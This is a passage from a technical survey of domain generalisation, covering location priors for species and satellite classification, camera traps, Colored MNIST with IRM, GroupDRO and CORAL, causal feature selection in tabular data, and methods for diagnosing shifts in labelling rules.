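The domains in the other dataset, LT-ImageNet, differ only in label frequencies, because each category's images come from the same collection in every domain. Each of the 50 training domains has 350 images for each of 100 randomly chosen categories and 35 for each of the other 400. The informed classifier scored 56.1% on new domains, compared with 53.7% for pooled ERM. Its lead averaged about 3.5 points when the imbalance was most severe and about 1.8 points when it was mildest. Differences in label frequencies alone can therefore produce a larger gain than the one on Geo-YFCC.

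### Species recognition

Many species are hard to tell apart in a picture, but biologists know roughly where and when each one occurs. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a model to estimate how likely a species is at a given location and time of year. Multiplying its output by the probabilities from an ordinary image classifier improved accuracy on several difficult datasets. The model's output does not depend on the picture, so this method can exploit only differences in how often species occur across locations and times of year.

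More recent work uses *location encoders*, which turn latitude and longitude into a list of features. According to *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026), GeoCLIP learned its features by matching photographs with their locations, and SatCLIP did the same with satellite images. Another encoder, SINR, learned to predict which species occur at a location.

Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, compared four ways of combining such features with an image:

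- **Multiplying**, as Mac Aodha and colleagues did.
- **Appending** the location features to the image features, followed by a linear layer.
- **Rescaling** each image feature by an amount that depends on the location, a method called FiLM.
- **Weighted heads**, a version of D3G that chooses the weights by location.

At a given location, multiplying and appending only add a constant to each class's log score, while rescaling and weighted heads can change how the classifier uses the image. The table shows the results with GeoCLIP features. In every location-aware row, an extra training loss encouraged the location features to predict a broader domain, such as the continent. iNat-Biomes contains wildlife photographs of 8,142 species. FMoW contains satellite images of land use. PovertyMap contains satellite images labelled with household wealth, and its score is the correlation between predicted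 and actual wealth.

| Method | iNat-Biomes, average | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst continent | PovertyMap, average | PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 58.8% | 67.1% | 47.6% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Multiplying | 72.6% | 66.8% | 50.9% | – | – |
| Appending | 73.6% | 66.2% | 52.0% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Rescaling | 53.1% | 66.9% | 51.7% | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Weighted heads | 60.7% | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 | 0.46 |

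On iNat-Biomes, location raised accuracy by almost 15 points, the largest credible gain from domain information in these image experiments. Multiplying alone accounts for 13.8 of those points. Weighted heads and appending, the two methods that could let location change how an image is read, did much worse, though perhaps only because they are harder to train. On this dataset, weighted heads need about 234 million trainable parameters and appending needs about 19 million. Location may change how some images should be read, but the gain can be explained without that.

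The location also has to be precise. When Crasto and Rolf replaced the coordinates with one of 14 biome names, such as tundra or mangroves, appending this label scored 57.4%, slightly below pooled ERM. A rainforest in Brazil and one in Indonesia belong to the same biome but share few species.

However, this is not a test on unseen domains, because the test photographs come from the same 14 biomes as the training photographs, in different proportions. Montane grassland, for example, supplies 0.3% of the training images and 16% of the test images. A test photograph may well have been taken near many training photographs, where the classifier has already been trained on the local species.

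### Camera traps

A *camera trap* is an automatic camera that photographs passing animals. Ecologists regularly install new ones, but early studies did not test performance at new locations. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), the source of DomainBed's Terra Incognita dataset, lists earlier results as high as 94.9%, none on unseen locations.

Each camera records only a few species. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), one group of 32 cameras recorded between 7 and 17 classes each. iWildCam has 182 species overall, and *DataS^3* (2025) says that both species and backgrounds vary between its cameras. Given a list of the dozen species a new camera was likely to record, a classifier could rule out most wrong answers without processing the image any differently.

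This may be how LADDER gained accuracy on iWildCam. Dubey and colleagues' embeddings raised accuracy on Terra Incognita by only 1.1 points, from 46.2% to 47.3%. With its three training cameras, a model has little opportunity to learn how a camera's images relate to the mix of species around it.

Useful metadata for a new camera could include its location, the date and the temperature. *Metadata augmented deep neural networks for wild animal classification* (2024) uses all three. Most of its images came without a temperature, so the researchers looked up readings from nearby weather stations. They also gave the classifier a 1 or a 0 showing whether the temperature was valid, so that it could learn to ignore missing values.

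Even knowing a camera's location may help little in a new region. According to *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025), the cameras in a later version of iWildCam are spread over 12 countries but tightly clustered in small conservation zones. A classifier can learn which species live in those zones, but it has far less evidence about the land between them.

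### Satellite images

FMoW has a shift over time as well as differences between places. According to Koh and colleagues, it covers more than 200 countries from 2002 to 2018, and its training images date from before 2013. Every continent in the test set also appears in the training data, but Africa supplies 2% of the training images and 12% of the test images.

The best evidence for a changed reading is the worst-continent column for FMoW in the table above. Weighted heads score 55.8%, about four points above the better of the two methods that only add constants. The standard errors over three runs are 0.7 and 0.3 points, so the difference is probably real.

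But the average accuracy doesn't improve. If the worst continent is Africa, a gain of eight points there should raise the average by about one point. The average fell by half a point, so accuracy on the other continents must have fallen. DRO made a similar trade without domain information at test time, raising the worst-continent score from 47.6% to 50.0% and lowering the average to 65.0%. The theorems about posterior drift concern the average error, and on that measure FMoW offers little support for them. One version of weighted heads, trained without the extra loss, averaged 70.0%, but no other location-aware version exceeded pooled ERM's 67.1%, so the 70.0% result needs replication.

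On PovertyMap, location information improved both scores. Because the outcome is numerical, the average wealth of a place plays the role that label frequencies play in classification, and appending location information can capture it. Appending accounts for 0.09 of the 0.12 gain in the worse group. Rescaling adds the other 0.03, possibly because similar roofs and roads indicate different levels of wealth in different places, but the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so this extra gain could be noise.

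Networks can learn relationships that change across domains when the data contain those changes. *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (2026) tests whether a small network can recover effects whose size varies from place to place. At the county scale, most encoders recovered even the harder of two effects well, with correlations of about 0.92 to 0.95, and raw coordinates did almost as well as any encoder. At the global scale, raw coordinates reached 0.926 and the best encoder 0.991. Pretraining the encoders by matching them with images generally didn't help, which suggests that GeoCLIP's advantage on photographs comes from the information it encodes about places rather than from a better representation of coordinates.

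A more direct approach is to measure the two kinds of difference separately. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) split a drop in performance into a part due to a change in the distribution of a chosen quantity and a part due to changes in everything else given that quantity. If the quantity is the label, the method separates changes in label frequencies from changes in what each class looks like.

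### Places absent from the training data

Coordinates are risky metadata when a model is applied to a new region. Karimzadeh, Wang and Crooks (2025), in *Performance and Generalizability Impacts of Incorporating Geolocation into Deep Learning*, estimated daily air pollution in the United States from satellite and ground data. Adding latitude and longitude improved the estimates within the training regions but could make them worse outside. The researchers attribute this to coordinates standing in for local influences that the model's other inputs don't capture. If a factory raises pollution around a certain point, for example, a network may learn to link those coordinates with high pollution, which doesn't help it estimate pollution in a new region.

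In a competition, the same problem can make a method look better than it is. Karimzadeh and colleagues mention a sea ice mapping contest in which the winning team used location as an input and the test area lay inside the training area.

GeoCLIP features improved the pollution estimates both inside and outside the training regions. GeoCLIP was trained on photographs from around the world, so its features can represent a new region in terms that also apply to familiar ones. But SatCLIP did not perform the same way, and maps made with the encoders showed artificial patterns where the pretraining data were sparse.

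Another option is to describe the place by its measured properties. Rao and Rolf (2025), in *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization*, added layers such as elevation and land cover to satellite images. This helped most when labels were scarce and when the test places lay outside the training area. Such layers vary within an image, so in the terms of the online shop example they belong partly to $x$ and not only to $m$. They avoid the main weakness of coordinates, which is that a new region's coordinates are always new. An elevation of 2,000 metres can occur in both old and new regions.

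## Spurious correlations and test domains unlike the training domains

Coordinates can mislead a pollution model in a new region because their link with pollution was local, and a classifier's ordinary inputs can mislead it for the same reason. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of its training cows stand in green pastures and most of its camels in deserts, so it learns to label green landscapes as cows and fails on a cow on a beach. The link between grass and cows is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it improves predictions in the training domains but we have no reason to expect it elsewhere.

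The background is part of the input, so a change in its correlation with the label changes $P(Y|X)$, which is posterior drift. Yet researchers usually try to make the classifier ignore the background, and seldom give it information about the domain.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to study this case. They made each domain in three steps:

1. Give each handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
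2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label to predict, so the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image green for label 0 and red for label 1, then swap the colour in some of the images: 10% and 20% in the two training domains, and 90% in the test domain.

The table follows from these rates. "Agree" means that shape and colour suggest the same label.

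| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape and colour agree | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| Colour is right when they agree | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Colour is right when they disagree | 75% | 57% | 4% |

In both training domains, the most likely label is the one the colour indicates, whatever the shape. The pooled optimum therefore predicts from colour alone, and it is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test. A classifier that predicts from shape alone is right 75% of the time in every domain. A classifier that also receives the test domain's identity as an input predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates, even when the shape agrees with the colour, and is right 90% of the time there.

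So a universal Bayes classifier exists for the two training domains. The only clue that the rule will reverse is that the label probabilities differ between these domains, since the best labels follow the same rule in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
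| Pooled ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Pooled ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, presumably because the network memorised some of the labels. Its test accuracy is above 10%, so the network used shape a little.

### Recognising a reversed domain from unlabelled images

Unlabelled images are enough to tell the three domains apart, because shape and colour agree at a different rate in each. If colour matches the label in a share $q$ of the images, shape and colour agree in a share $a = 0.25 + 0.5q$. By this formula, 30% agreement means that colour matches only 10% of the labels, so a learner using it could reach 90% accuracy without test labels by predicting the opposite of what colour indicates.

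A model would not learn this formula from two training domains, because they provide only two points. The straight line through those points happens to give the right answer for the test domain, but many curves also fit them. Many of these curves are right for the test domain but wrong elsewhere, and many others are wrong for the test domain. The test domain's agreement rate is also seven times as far from the nearest training rate as the two training rates are from each other. And since following colour is best in both training domains, using the agreement rate would not improve training accuracy.

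The formula also depends on shape continuing to match 75% of the labels. If colour still matched 90% and shape only 25%, they would again agree in 30% of the images, but the best rule would be to follow colour. A learner can't tell these cases apart using unlabelled test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a learner without data from the test domain has to assume that something stays the same. Here the learner needs such an assumption even with unlabelled test data.

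With enough varied training domains, metadata would help. Suppose the rate at which colour matches the label varies evenly across domains from 0% to 100%. Colour is then useless on average, so the best pooled classifier uses shape and is right 75% of the time. A classifier that knows the domain can use colour, the reverse of colour, or shape, whichever is most reliable there, and is right about 81% of the time. Ignoring colour is therefore mainly useful when the training domains are too few or too similar to show how its relationship to the label varies.

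### Average and worst-case error

The theorems about pooled training concern the average error over domains drawn from the same population as the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues instead want a classifier with a low worst-case error,

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} R_d(f),$$

where $R_d(f)$ is the error in domain $d$ and $\mathcal{D}$ contains every domain that might occur, including ones unlike any in training.

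On Colored MNIST, the aims of high average accuracy and low worst-case error can favour different classifiers. A classifier that uses colour is 85% accurate on average in domains like the training ones and 10% accurate in reversed ones, while one that uses shape is 75% accurate in all of them. The colour classifier is better on average if fewer than about 13% of future domains are reversed, but the shape classifier has the lower worst-case error if any of them might be.

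If its training domains were representative, pooled ERM would find whichever of these two rules is better on average. If more than 13% of the training domains were reversed, colour would match fewer than 75% of the labels in the merged data, and the pooled optimum would switch to shape. Pooled ERM fails on Colored MNIST because the training sample doesn't represent the test domain, so the failure doesn't contradict the theorems.

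A method can improve accuracy on the worst domain without improving average accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that its method had the highest accuracy on the worst domain, but an average accuracy only competitive with that of other methods.

### What IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL optimise

IRM is designed to learn features of the input, $\Phi(x)$, for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Under log loss, this means that the label probabilities given the features are the same in every domain, so only covariate shift remains.

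Checking that condition exactly would require fitting a separate classifier in each domain at every training step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the classifier's scores by a dummy number $w$ and minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \sum_e \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2,$$

where $\Phi$ is now the whole classifier, $R_e$ is its loss in training domain $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If making the scores larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some domain, the gradient there is not zero, and the penalty increases.

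For example, a classifier that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first training domain and overconfident in the second, so its penalty, the sum of the squared gradients, is about 0.015. A classifier that predicts from shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both domains, so its penalty is zero, but its total log loss is about 0.28 higher. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the shape classifier only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

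GroupDRO, the version of DRO that treats each domain as a group, minimises the largest loss on any training domain:

$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under regularity conditions, a solution of such a problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. On Colored MNIST, no weighting of the two training domains helps, because colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of examples in any mixture.

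GroupDRO can beat pooled ERM if the test domain resembles a neglected training domain. Suppose colour matches 90%, 90% and 50% of the labels in three training domains. The average is 77%, so pooled ERM still follows colour. But colour has a 50% error rate in the third domain, while shape's error rate never exceeds 25% in any of them, so GroupDRO, which minimises the worst domain's error rate, follows shape. In a test domain where colour matches only 10% of the labels, accuracy is then 75% instead of 10%.

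CORAL adds a penalty for differences between domains in the features' means $\mu_e$ and covariances $C_e$:

$$\sum_e R_e + \lambda \sum_{e < e'} \left( \|\mu_e - \mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e - C_{e'}\|^2 \right).$$

CORAL doesn't stop a model from using colour on Colored MNIST. About half the images are red in every domain, so a colour feature has the same mean and variance in all of them, and its penalty is zero. The relationship between colour and label changes across domains, but CORAL doesn't compare it.

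Alignment is better suited to cases where a misleading feature, such as a drawing style, becomes more or less common. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports average accuracies of 62.4% for CORAL, 60.6% for both pooled ERM and GroupDRO, and 58.0% for IRM on the four styles of Office-Home, using DomainBed's default settings.

Comparing features separately for each label would detect the problem with colour. Among images with label 1, 90% are red in the first training domain and 80% in the second, while the shapes are distributed the same way in both. But this variant can fail when the stable feature changes between domains. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives an example where an input has an offset of 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 0 at test. Changes in the stable feature cancel the offset in training, so within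 each class the input has the same distribution in both domains, and a cut-off at 1.5 classifies both perfectly. In the test domain, the positive examples are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the same cut-off misses three quarters of them.

### Choosing how strongly to penalise

IRM's success on Colored MNIST has been hard to repeat. With the same swap rates, *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) reports test accuracies of 15.2% for IRM and 28.3% for ERM. On a reversed version of the task, *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reports about 10% for each of ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and CORAL.

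One possible reason is the choice of $\lambda$. In the original experiment, IRM's training accuracy was 17 points below ERM's, so anyone who chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out training data would probably reject the settings that made IRM work. In the TCRI paper, selecting models by how nearly their features satisfied an independence condition worked better than selecting them by validation accuracy.

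How well IRMv1 works also depends on which feature is stable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) tested versions of Colored MNIST in which colour's link with the label was stable while shape's link changed. IRMv1's failures were most evident in those versions.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the features have rank $r$, a rule that is invariant across more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training domains is invariant everywhere. For $d = 20$ and $r = 10$, that means at least 13 domains. In simulations with 20 inputs, three domains were enough for IRM to estimate the weights better than ERM did. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, and Rosenfeld and colleagues later showed how IRM can fail on them.

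Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's method scored 76% on the reversed task. It assumes that the mix of different kinds of people or situations changes between domains but each kind keeps the same labelling rule, as when a new panel of annotators contains more members of one group. An adversary searches for the mix consistent with the training data on which the classifier does worst, and the method trains the classifier on that mix. The method needs pretrained features that represent the hidden kinds linearly, but it doesn't need to find features with a stable link to the label. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe its results on PACS and Office-Home as competitive, though its assumptions hold only approximately there.

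### When pooled training drops the misleading feature

Zheng and Teng argue that ERM itself approaches an invariant predictor when the training domains differ enough. They kept the swap rate at 10% in one training domain and raised it in the other. As the gap between the two rates grew from 10 to 55 percentage points, ERM's accuracy on the reversed test domain rose from 28% to 56%.

A simpler explanation is that colour became less reliable on average. If colour matches 90% of the labels in one domain and 50% in another, the merged data have the same distribution as a single domain where it matches 70%. Pooled ERM uses only the merged data, so its optimum is the same in both cases. To test the effect of the gap itself, one would have to widen the gap between the two rates while keeping their average fixed.

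The table shows test accuracy for two of their training sets.

| Colour matches in training | Pooled ERM | IRM | ERM on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 28.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

Even with the wider gap, ERM relied on colour. When Zheng and Teng switched red and green in the test images, its accuracy rose by 27 points, compared with 10 points for IRM. In theory, shape is the better guide, since it matches 75% of the labels and colour only 70% on average. But their greyscale network predicted only about 65% of labels correctly from shape, so colour was still the better guide for networks trained this way.

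Their theorems don't settle the matter. The main one bounds the share of domains in which a classifier is far from the correct rule, and the bound improves as the permitted distance between domains grows. As stated, the theorem holds for any estimate, however it was obtained, which can't be right because that would include a classifier that gets every label wrong.

### Causal features in tabular data

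In Colored MNIST, the label determines the colour. Causal theory suggests predicting the label from its causes rather than from effects such as colour, because the way the causes produce the label should stay the same when other things change. If the data include all the direct causes, and test domains may change any other variable by any amount, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error.

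Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the inputs by what is known about their causal relation to the label. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causes, obesity as only "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also increase weight, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of model on each selection of inputs and on all the inputs.

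Models using all the inputs were more accurate than models using only causal inputs in every task, in both training and new domains. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. Adding effects of the label to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new domains, whereas one would expect accuracy to fall if the links between the label and those effects had reversed. On the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM and similar methods generally did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal inputs.

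This is strong evidence against choosing inputs by causal status in ordinary tabular data, but weaker evidence against the theory, because many direct causes were probably missing and the sets of inputs selected as causal were sometimes very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. The relation to the label changed most for many of the supposedly causal inputs and hardly changed for many of the others. In the income data, it changed a lot for place of birth and race, which were both classed as causal. Unmeasured common causes or mistakes in the causal classification could explain this.

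They also simulated a case where dropping inputs helps. The outcome is $y = ax + s\,b^\top r$ plus noise, with $s = 1$ in training. A model that used both $x$ and $r$ predicted best when $s$ stayed at 1, and a model that used only $x$ predicted best when $s$ became $-1$. If $x$ and $r$ are independent with mean zero, the full model's extra squared error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ and the smaller model's to $s^2$, so dropping $r$ reduces the error only when $s < 1/2$, meaning the link between $r$ and $y$ has lost more than half its strength. The links in most of Nastl and Hardt's data probably weakened less than that.

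Causal direction may also explain why pooling does well on images. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, in a dialogue at the end of their paper, that people label images by looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. If annotators label in similar ways, $P(Y|X)$ then stays stable. This explanation fits PACS but not the sentiment data, where annotators often disagree about the same text.

### Using a few test labels

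Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant methods often perform worse than ERM. One usually can't tell from the training domains which inputs have a stable relationship with the label, and the stable inputs may predict poorly by themselves.

Suppose a doctor knows the causes of a skin cancer but isn't sure whether a certain symptom is related to the cancer in the same way in a new population. One model could predict the cancer from the causes alone, and another could also use the symptom. Kostin and colleagues ask how many labelled patients from the new population are needed to choose between such models. Using these labels makes this a domain adaptation problem.

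For linear regression with $K$ candidates, they show that about $\log K / \Delta$ labelled examples are enough, where $\Delta$ is the gap in squared error between the best candidate and the next best. This requires plentiful training data and inputs that are not too different. For two candidates and a gap of 0.01, this is about 70 examples, ignoring constants. Simply choosing the candidate with the lower error on those examples may take about 7,000. If the gap is much smaller than the sample size allows for, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list of candidates.

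They also show that, in their model, large changes between populations produce large gaps. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large. This could explain why it did not help on Nastl and Hardt's tasks, if the shifts there were mild.

### Features that are stable in only some domains

A feature may be reliable in some domains and misleading in others. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* that forcing features to look alike in every domain discards too much information when this happens. They prove that if a method matches the features exactly across domains within each class, adding domains can only reduce the information the features contain about the label, as measured on the same data.

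Colored MNIST shows how much information can be lost. In the first training domain alone, shape and colour together provide about 0.60 bits about the label. Once the method also has to match the second domain, it must drop colour, and shape alone provides 0.19 bits. But colour misleads the classifier in the reversed domain, so the theorem doesn't imply that test accuracy falls.

Nguyen and colleagues report that, in experiments with a fixed training budget, test accuracy rose at first as they added source domains, then declined. They attribute the decline to aligning the domains too strongly. They instead train several small expert networks and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets for a given input. The method aligns two domains within an expert only to the extent that the router sends both to that expert. They report better accuracy than strong baselines on DomainBed and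 less decline as domains are added.

The router uses only the input, so the method is still domain-blind and can switch rules between domains only if their inputs differ.

### Adversarially chosen domains

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study what a learner can guarantee without assuming any relation between training and test domains. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that well-funded hospitals develop and rural clinics then use. They consider the classifiers whose error is at most $\beta$ in every training domain. In the new domain, the learner must do about as well as the worst of these classifiers.

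Suppose the only candidate rules on Colored MNIST are "follow colour" and "follow shape", and $\beta$ is 30%. The two training domains rule out neither, so the learner is guaranteed only to do about as well as the colour rule, which is wrong 90% of the time in the reversed domain. Adding a third training domain where colour matches half the labels rules out the colour rule, and the guaranteed error falls to about 25%. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether the misleading feature predicts poorly in at least one training domain.

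For classifiers of VC dimension $d$ and $k$ training domains, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case grows like $kd$. If the learner may keep classifiers that exceed the limit in a share $\gamma$ of the domains, it can sample from only some of the domains, and the number falls to about $d/\gamma$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma = 1\%$, this saves about 90% of the examples. However, if colour is misleading in only 5 of the 1,000 training domains, the learner may keep a classifier that relies on colour, and the guarantee no longer protects against a domain where colour's correlation with the label is reversed.

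In the worst case, labelled examples from the new domain reduce the amount of training data needed only when there are nearly enough of them to learn from that domain alone. Kostin and colleagues' learner can do better with few labels because it starts with a short list of candidates, at least one of which must predict well in the new domain.

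## Finding out which kind of shift a dataset has

Before collecting customer profiles, a shop with labelled reviews from many customers can check whether profiles could improve its predictions by testing whether the best label for the same words changes from one customer to another. The most direct test needs almost no modelling, but few datasets allow it.

### Comparing labels for the same input

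When several annotators rate the same sentence, one can check directly whether different groups usually give it different labels. Product reviews rarely allow this.

Counting disagreements between two groups' majority labels exaggerates the drift. If annotators in both groups have a 60% chance of calling each sentence offensive, the best label is the same for both groups. But with five annotators from each group, the majority labels will still differ on about 43% of sentences. To see how much disagreement comes from chance, one can randomly reassign the annotators to the two groups many times and count the disagreements each time. Only disagreement beyond what these random groupings produce is evidence that the groups differ.

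Even then, the best label may be the same for both groups, as with the comment that 60% of men and 70% of women called offensive. Showing that the best label differs between the groups requires more labels per sentence or a model that combines evidence from similar sentences.

### Comparing classifiers on shared inputs

When inputs rarely repeat, one can train a separate classifier on each domain and compare their predictions for the same inputs. The comparison should cover only the kinds of input that both domains contain. Otherwise, a classifier's guesses about unfamiliar inputs can be mistaken for a change in the labeling rule, as probably happened in the concept-shift figures for PACS.

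Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a *domain classifier* to estimate, from $x$ alone, which of two domains an example came from.
2. Weight each example by the estimated probability that it came from the other domain (assuming equal sample sizes), so that inputs typical of only one domain count for little.
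3. Fit one predictor to each domain's weighted examples.
4. Fit a small decision tree to the size of the difference between the two predictors, to describe in simple rules where they disagree.

The weighting also helps when the model is too simple. It fits both predictors to the same distribution of inputs, so they should make the same mistakes if the domains share a labelling rule. Any difference between them comes from the labels, badly estimated weights or chance. To measure the effect of chance, one can split a single domain in half and compare predictors trained on the two halves.

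Comparing each domain's own classifier with the pooled one on new examples from that domain also helps. The pooled classifier may do better only because it has more data, so it should also be trained on a pooled sample the same size as the domain's training set. If the domain's own classifier is more accurate, the rule may have changed between domains, or the pooled model may be too simple to fit a rule they all share, as in the threshold example.

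### Held-out domains and shuffled metadata

The rules may differ in ways that the available metadata doesn't reveal. To find out whether metadata helps, one can hold out whole domains, train $f(x)$ and $f(x, m)$ on the others, and compare their errors on the held-out domains. All of a customer's reviews must be on the same side of the split, or the metadata may just identify customers whose reviews were in the training data.

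The precision of this comparison depends mainly on the number of held-out domains. Suppose metadata improves accuracy by 2 points on average across 25 held-out customers, and the gain has a standard deviation of 8 points between customers. The standard error is then $8/\sqrt{25} = 1.6$ points, so the gain could easily be chance, even if each customer has written thousands of reviews.

If there is no gain, the rule may be shared, the metadata may be uninformative, or there may be too few training domains to learn what the metadata means. If there is a gain, one control that can help explain it is to shuffle the metadata between domains, so that all of Anna's reviews carry Ben's profile, for example, and then train and test again. The shuffled profiles carry no information about a new customer's rating habits, so any gain that remains can't come from what the profiles describe. It might come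 from the additional parameters or from better training, which the style descriptions in the PACS experiment may have provided.

Repeating the shuffle gives a significance test. If the real metadata produces a larger gain than any of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1%.

Shuffling only at test time takes less compute than retraining, and Dubey and colleagues did something similar when they gave their classifier the description of a random other country. But this can exaggerate the value of metadata. In the example where two groups with 80% and 20% of the annotators dispute 30% of sentences, a classifier has an error rate of 10% with correct profiles and 17.7% with random profiles at test time, an apparent benefit of 7.7 points. The true benefit is 4.8 points, because a pooled classifier has an error rate of 14.8%. A classifier retrained on shuffled profiles would learn to ignore them and get close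 to the pooled rate.

A gain that disappears after shuffling does come from the metadata, but the metadata may only be compensating for a model that is too simple, as in the threshold example. Repeating the comparison with larger models can help check this, because Zhu and colleagues' Proposition 2 suggests that a gain caused by too simple a model should eventually vanish as the model grows.

### Splitting a drop in performance

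When a classifier does worse in a new domain, the inputs may have become harder or their relation to the labels may have changed. Cai and colleagues' method estimates how much each contributes.

Let $P$ be the training domain, $Q$ the new one, and $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ the frequencies of an input in each. For a fixed classifier, let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be its error rates on input $x$ in the two domains. These can be compared only on inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared input distribution $S$,

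$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either domain. The increase in error is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{change in } X,\; P \to S} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{change in } Y|X} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{change in } X,\; S \to Q}.$$

The two $X$ terms make up the part due to the inputs. The first is large if the new domain has more of the familiar inputs that were already hard. The last is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

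Suppose a shop's classifier predicts a high rating for reviews that say "works fine" and a low rating for reviews that say "broke in a week", and the shop applies it to a new group of customers.

| | "Works fine" | "Broke in a week" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training reviews | 80% | 20% |
| Share of new reviews | 20% | 80% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate, training customers | 10% | 30% |
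| Error rate, new customers | 30% | 40% |

The average error is 14% on the training customers and 38% on the new ones. On the shared distribution, it is 20% with the training customers' error rates and 35% with the new customers'. The 24-point increase therefore consists of 6 points from the change in $X$ between the training customers and the shared distribution, 15 from the change in $Y|X$, and 3 from the change in $X$ between the shared distribution and the new customers.

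In practice, the weights for the shared distribution come from a domain classifier, as in Liu and colleagues' procedure. The method needs labels from both domains, so in domain generalisation it works only on pairs of source domains. The two domains' inputs must also overlap.

The $Y|X$ term can be large even when the best label after each phrase is the same for both groups, as in the example, where every error rate is below 50%. The term can also be zero when the best label does change. If the error rate rises from 40% to 60% after "works fine" and falls from 30% to 10% after "broke in a week", the average on the shared distribution stays at 35%, but the best label after "works fine" flips.

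### What the split suggests doing

Cai and colleagues tested the method on employment predictions from US census data, in three cases where they knew what had changed. In one, they trained a classifier on data from West Virginia, without information about education, and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. In another, the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and in the third it over-represented them. The table shows the estimated contributions in percentage points.

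| Training data | $X$, $P \to S$ | $Y\|X$ | $X$, $S \to Q$ | Remedy | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, education missing | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

The method attributed most of each drop to the right kind of change, with standard errors of at most 1.3 points. The Maryland case also shows that $Y|X$ depends on what $X$ includes. Leaving out education made the relation between inputs and employment look different in the two states, and adding it removed most of the problem.

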